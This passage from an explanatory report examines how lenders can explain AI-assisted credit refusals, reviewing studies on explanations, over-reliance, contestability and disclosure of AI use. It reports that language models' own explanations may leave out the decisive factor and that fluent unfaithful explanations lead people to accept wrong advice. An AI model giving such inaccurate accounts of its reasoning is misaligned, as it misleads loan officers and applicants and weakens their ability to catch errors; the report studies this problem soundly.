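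The Allen Institute for AI released a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. Within seconds, it finds passages in the training data of the institute's own models that match parts of an answer word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. The tool also needs the full training data, which most large developers keep secret.

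Such links can help a developer find the source of an error or a copyright holder find a copied text, but they are of little use to the refused applicant. A refusal probably depends slightly on each of a vast number of documents, and the applicant cannot correct them or learn from them what to change.

### Which evidence could support a legal duty to explain?

A lender in the EU has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the applicant's data, in terms an ordinary person can follow. The model's own explanation is easy to follow but may leave out the decisive factor, and the lender cannot tell from the text when it does. Attribution graphs come closer to what the model did, but they succeed too rarely, take expert work and are unreadable for most applicants. They are better suited to investigating a model suspected of using a forbidden factor.

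Of these kinds of evidence, only citations could support part of the duty today. They can show which data the lender had about the applicant and where each item came from, but not how much each item counted in the decision. A letter with perfect citations would therefore still be an incomplete explanation.

The lender can avoid most of the problem by using the language model only to extract the income, the debt ratio and the number of missed payments from the file, with a citation for each. A readable scorecard would then calculate the score of 40 from these three inputs. The explanation of the score would be exact, and a loan officer could check the inputs against the cited pages. However, the scorecard would ignore everything else in the file, such as the hospital stay, so the officer would have to weigh that information personally.

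If the lender wants the language model to make the recommendation itself, it should test the model's stated reasons by changing the file. It could run the model 100 times on the real file and 100 times on a copy with one missed payment instead of three. If the model recommended refusal 92 times on the original and 8 times on the copy, the lender would have good evidence that the missed payments were decisive. This also works with a rented model, as long as the developer still offers the same version.

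Such a test covers only the reasons somebody thinks to try. The model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence, but it can help the lender find other reasons to test. For example, the branch manager's note might appear in it, and the lender could then delete the note and run the model again.

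## Do explanations and notices help the people who receive them?

A lender that has tested its model's reasons by changing the file can be fairly sure that they are true. But the loan officer may still accept a wrong score because a convincing reason came with it, and the applicant may not know what to do with the letter. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help, and the answer depends on which outcome researchers measure:

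| Outcome | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The officer can predict how a change in the application would move the score |
| Justified reliance | The officer accepts the score when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong |
| Better decisions | The lender refuses fewer people who would have repaid, and lends to fewer who would not |
| Successful challenges | An applicant with someone else's missed payments on file gets the refusal reversed |
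| Trust | The officer or the applicant rates the system highly in a questionnaire |

Trust is easy to measure, but an increase in trust doesn't show that explanations help. Suppose officers review a model's recommendations on 100 applications, and 80 of the recommendations are right. Without explanations, the officers accept 70 of the right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 80 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 76 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. They agree with the model in 92 cases instead of 80, but they still decide only 80 correctly. An applicant who trusts a mistaken refusal is even worse off, because they won't challenge it.

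Trust ratings also fail to reveal unfaithful explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an earlier study that showed people language-model answers one at a time. Participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with faithful ones.

### Does seeing the model's workings help people notice its errors?

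*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the weight of each feature, while others saw only the prediction. The predictions were almost always the same across these conditions.

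People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. However, they followed the model no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box followed theirs, although following it more closely would have made them more accurate. For the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model predicted too high a price because it gave bathrooms a large weight. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

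A loan officer could therefore pass a test of predicting the lender's scores and still fail to notice when a score is wrong. The result also weakens Rudin's argument that errors are easier to notice with readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the unusual apartment. The participants were laypeople new to the model, so officers who use the same scorecard every day might do better.

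### Do explanations improve joint decisions?

Many early studies found that people decide better when a model explains its advice, but in those studies the model was usually far better than the people. In one, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the model reached 87%, and people working with the model reached 75%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have improved their results, whether or not they understood the model.

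*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which the model was about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its judgement. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other tasks either. Explanations tended to make people accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

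In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either figure.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents an update, produced with AI agents and restricted to generative AI, that is more favourable to explanations. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, but the human-AI combination still fell 0.35 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The comparison is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The larger gain may also reflect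 persuasion, because people who work with a stronger AI do better when they agree with it more often.

### Trials in credit

Two experiments from 2025 resemble the loan officer's task. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right about seven of them. One group received only the advice. The others could also explore explanations, including Shapley values and counterfactuals, on a dashboard or in a chat.

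| What people received | Correct decisions | Agreement with the model | Kept their own right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Scripted chat with guidance on weighing the evidence | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chat run by a language model | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The differences in the last two columns were statistically significant, but the differences in correct decisions were not. The last column is only a rough measure, because each person received wrong advice in at most three cases, but the most fluent explanations still did the most harm. People who chatted with the language model also took almost three times as long as those who received only the advice, and understood the importance of the features less well than the other groups that received explanations.

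*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation among 288 people who each judged eight loan requests. Counterfactual explanations made participants more accurate, mainly when the model was right, but were harder to understand. Feature-importance explanations did not improve accuracy. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews two earlier experiments in which only examples of similar cases improved overall results. Feature-importance explanations, the most studied format, therefore have rather weak support as an aid to decisions.

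### Trials in medicine

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best results for explanations. In this trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the group without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis.

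Part of this advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

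Reviews of the medical literature differ on whether explanations help clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But those studies mostly compared doctors' accuracy before and after they received the AI's help, so the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than its explanation.

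An experiment can separate the effect of a model's explanations from the effect of its predictions by adding them one at a time. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians' estimates became more accurate when they saw the model's predictions. Adding explanations did not significantly change their reliance on the model or their reported trust in it. The clinicians did become more confident, but perhaps only because they were doing the task for the third time.

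### Answers from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these explanations on 308 people, using difficult yes-or-no questions. Half of the answers people saw were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
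|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high throughout because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources helped, although people opened them in only about a quarter of cases. The sources in the study were real and relevant, but a lender cannot assume that a model's citations will be.

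Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures put the share at about half. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with consistent ones. Training a model to write more consistent explanations might therefore remove a cue that leads people to rely less on wrong answers.

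Palod and colleagues tested people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. They showed high school graduates answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. People given no explanation rejected about 47% of the wrong answers, compared with about 45% for those shown the model's reasoning text, 42% for those shown an argument for the answer, and 53% for those shown arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so these results differ from the no-explanation group's by only about two to six judgements.

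### Can better design prevent over-reliance?

*Over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, can be severe even without explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography experiment in which 27 radiologists rated images with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

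Critics object that explanations make over-reliance worse, and the credit and language-model experiments support them. People may assume a system is competent just because it gives a fluent reason, or believe they understand more than they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds that some people over-rely to avoid responsibility. A loan officer whose manager questions every exception has that motive, and improving the screen design won't remove it.

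One remedy is to make people form their own judgement first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar *cognitive forcing* measures, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice, reduced over-reliance. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked for an estimate before introducing the model, people who could see its weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments, but this compares separate experiments, not randomly assigned groups. In a study by He and colleagues, everyone decided first and explanations still increased over-reliance, so deciding first may help but clearly isn't enough.

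Showing the model's uncertainty has mixed results. Cau and Spano found that people relied more on predictions with high displayed confidence, which helps only if those predictions are wrong less often. Bansal and colleagues showed people arguments for two possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate, since someone who doubts the model still has to find the right answer. Similarly, *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduces over-reliance, but often slows people down and does not reliably help them accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

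Showing people alternatives does not always make them more critical either. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists who received five possible diagnoses followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, while those who received a single diagnosis did so in 25% to 31%. A ranked list may look thorough without giving any reason to doubt its first entry. Palod and colleagues' participants, by contrast, read arguments against the answer.

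A specific warning may help the loan officer most. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some people that an apartment had an unusual combination of features, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's weights essentially disappeared. The lender could likewise show the model card's warning about unconfirmed dates of birth on the officer's screen, but it can only warn about problems it has anticipated.

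All these remedies need testing on the people who will use them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that about a third of the studies it covered used a simulated AI. Many experiments use paid online participants who have no career at stake, and show them far more wrong advice than a good model would give. Officers who see one error a month may become less watchful than these experiments suggest.

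### Do reasons help a refused applicant?

An applicant may see only one score, while an officer sees thousands and can learn from them. To contest a score, the applicant has to know that a decision was made and how to challenge it, get an explanation, and reach someone who will review the case. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) draws these steps from written submissions on the subject.

People want explanations for purposes besides appeals. One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal", but others pointed out that an explanation can also show someone that an appeal is pointless, or what to improve. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations help, because a good explanation might lead to fewer appeals overall but more from people whose records are wrong.

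Asking applicants whether they understand isn't a reliable test. In *Information That Matters* (2024), only 4 of 24 people said they did not understand an automated decision system well, even before their questions were answered. But when asked to explain the system, some could give much more detail than others. Perceived fairness is also hard to influence predictably. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) found that the style of explanation affected perceived fairness mainly when people could compare several styles, which a refused applicant cannot do.

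*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises studies suggesting that people find counterfactuals more useful than lists of features, especially after a refusal. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person may be worse than a list. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), one participant ruled out any income rise above 20% because it would require a new job. A lender could ask applicants about such limits before suggesting changes.

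*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactuals help people contest a decision rather than meet the lender's conditions. A counterfactual about missed payments can expose a wrong record. It is less help to someone who missed the payments while in hospital and thinks the lender should not count them, because the counterfactual is based on the lender's existing rule.

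These studies mostly measure what people say about explanations, often in invented cases. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) comes closer to measuring real behaviour, because its participants could try to improve their credit level and apply again, and their pay depended on the result. But it compared AI models, not explanations. None of these studies followed real applicants to see whether a better letter led to more corrected records or reversed refusals.

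A lender could run such a trial by randomly sending each refused applicant one of two versions of its refusal letter, though the number of letters needed would be feasible for a large bank and not for a university laboratory. Suppose 2% of refusals result from someone else's records, and the better letter raises the share of those applicants who get the error corrected from 10% to 20%. Corrections would rise from 2 to 4 per 1,000 letters. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the lender would need to send about 12,000 letters of each version.

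### What happens when people learn that AI was used?

A notice that a lender used AI, of the kind the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, can lower trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) examined what happens when supervisors, professors and others disclose that they used AI for work ranging from analysis to art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the 13 experiments involved more than 5,000 people, and those who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less.

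Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to doubts about whether using AI was legitimate. It occurred however the disclosure was worded, and whether disclosure was mandatory or voluntary. Staying silent is also risky, because people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their use of AI, according to another University of Arizona account. It is unclear whether the effect will fade as AI becomes more common. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) examined how much detail a notice should give newspaper readers, a question on which there was little research.

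The findings may not apply to lending, because they concern people who used generative AI in their own work, and a loan applicant may already expect a bank to calculate a score by computer. Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result either. The notice has served its purpose if it leads the applicant to ask for the reasons and discover the incorrect payment record.

The loss of trust gives organisations a motive to keep quiet, which is an argument for a legal duty to disclose. A duty would stop lenders from gaining an advantage over more honest competitors by saying nothing, although disclosure would still reduce trust. The notice should also tell applicants how to get the reasons for a decision and request a review, so that those who become suspicious can act on their suspicion.
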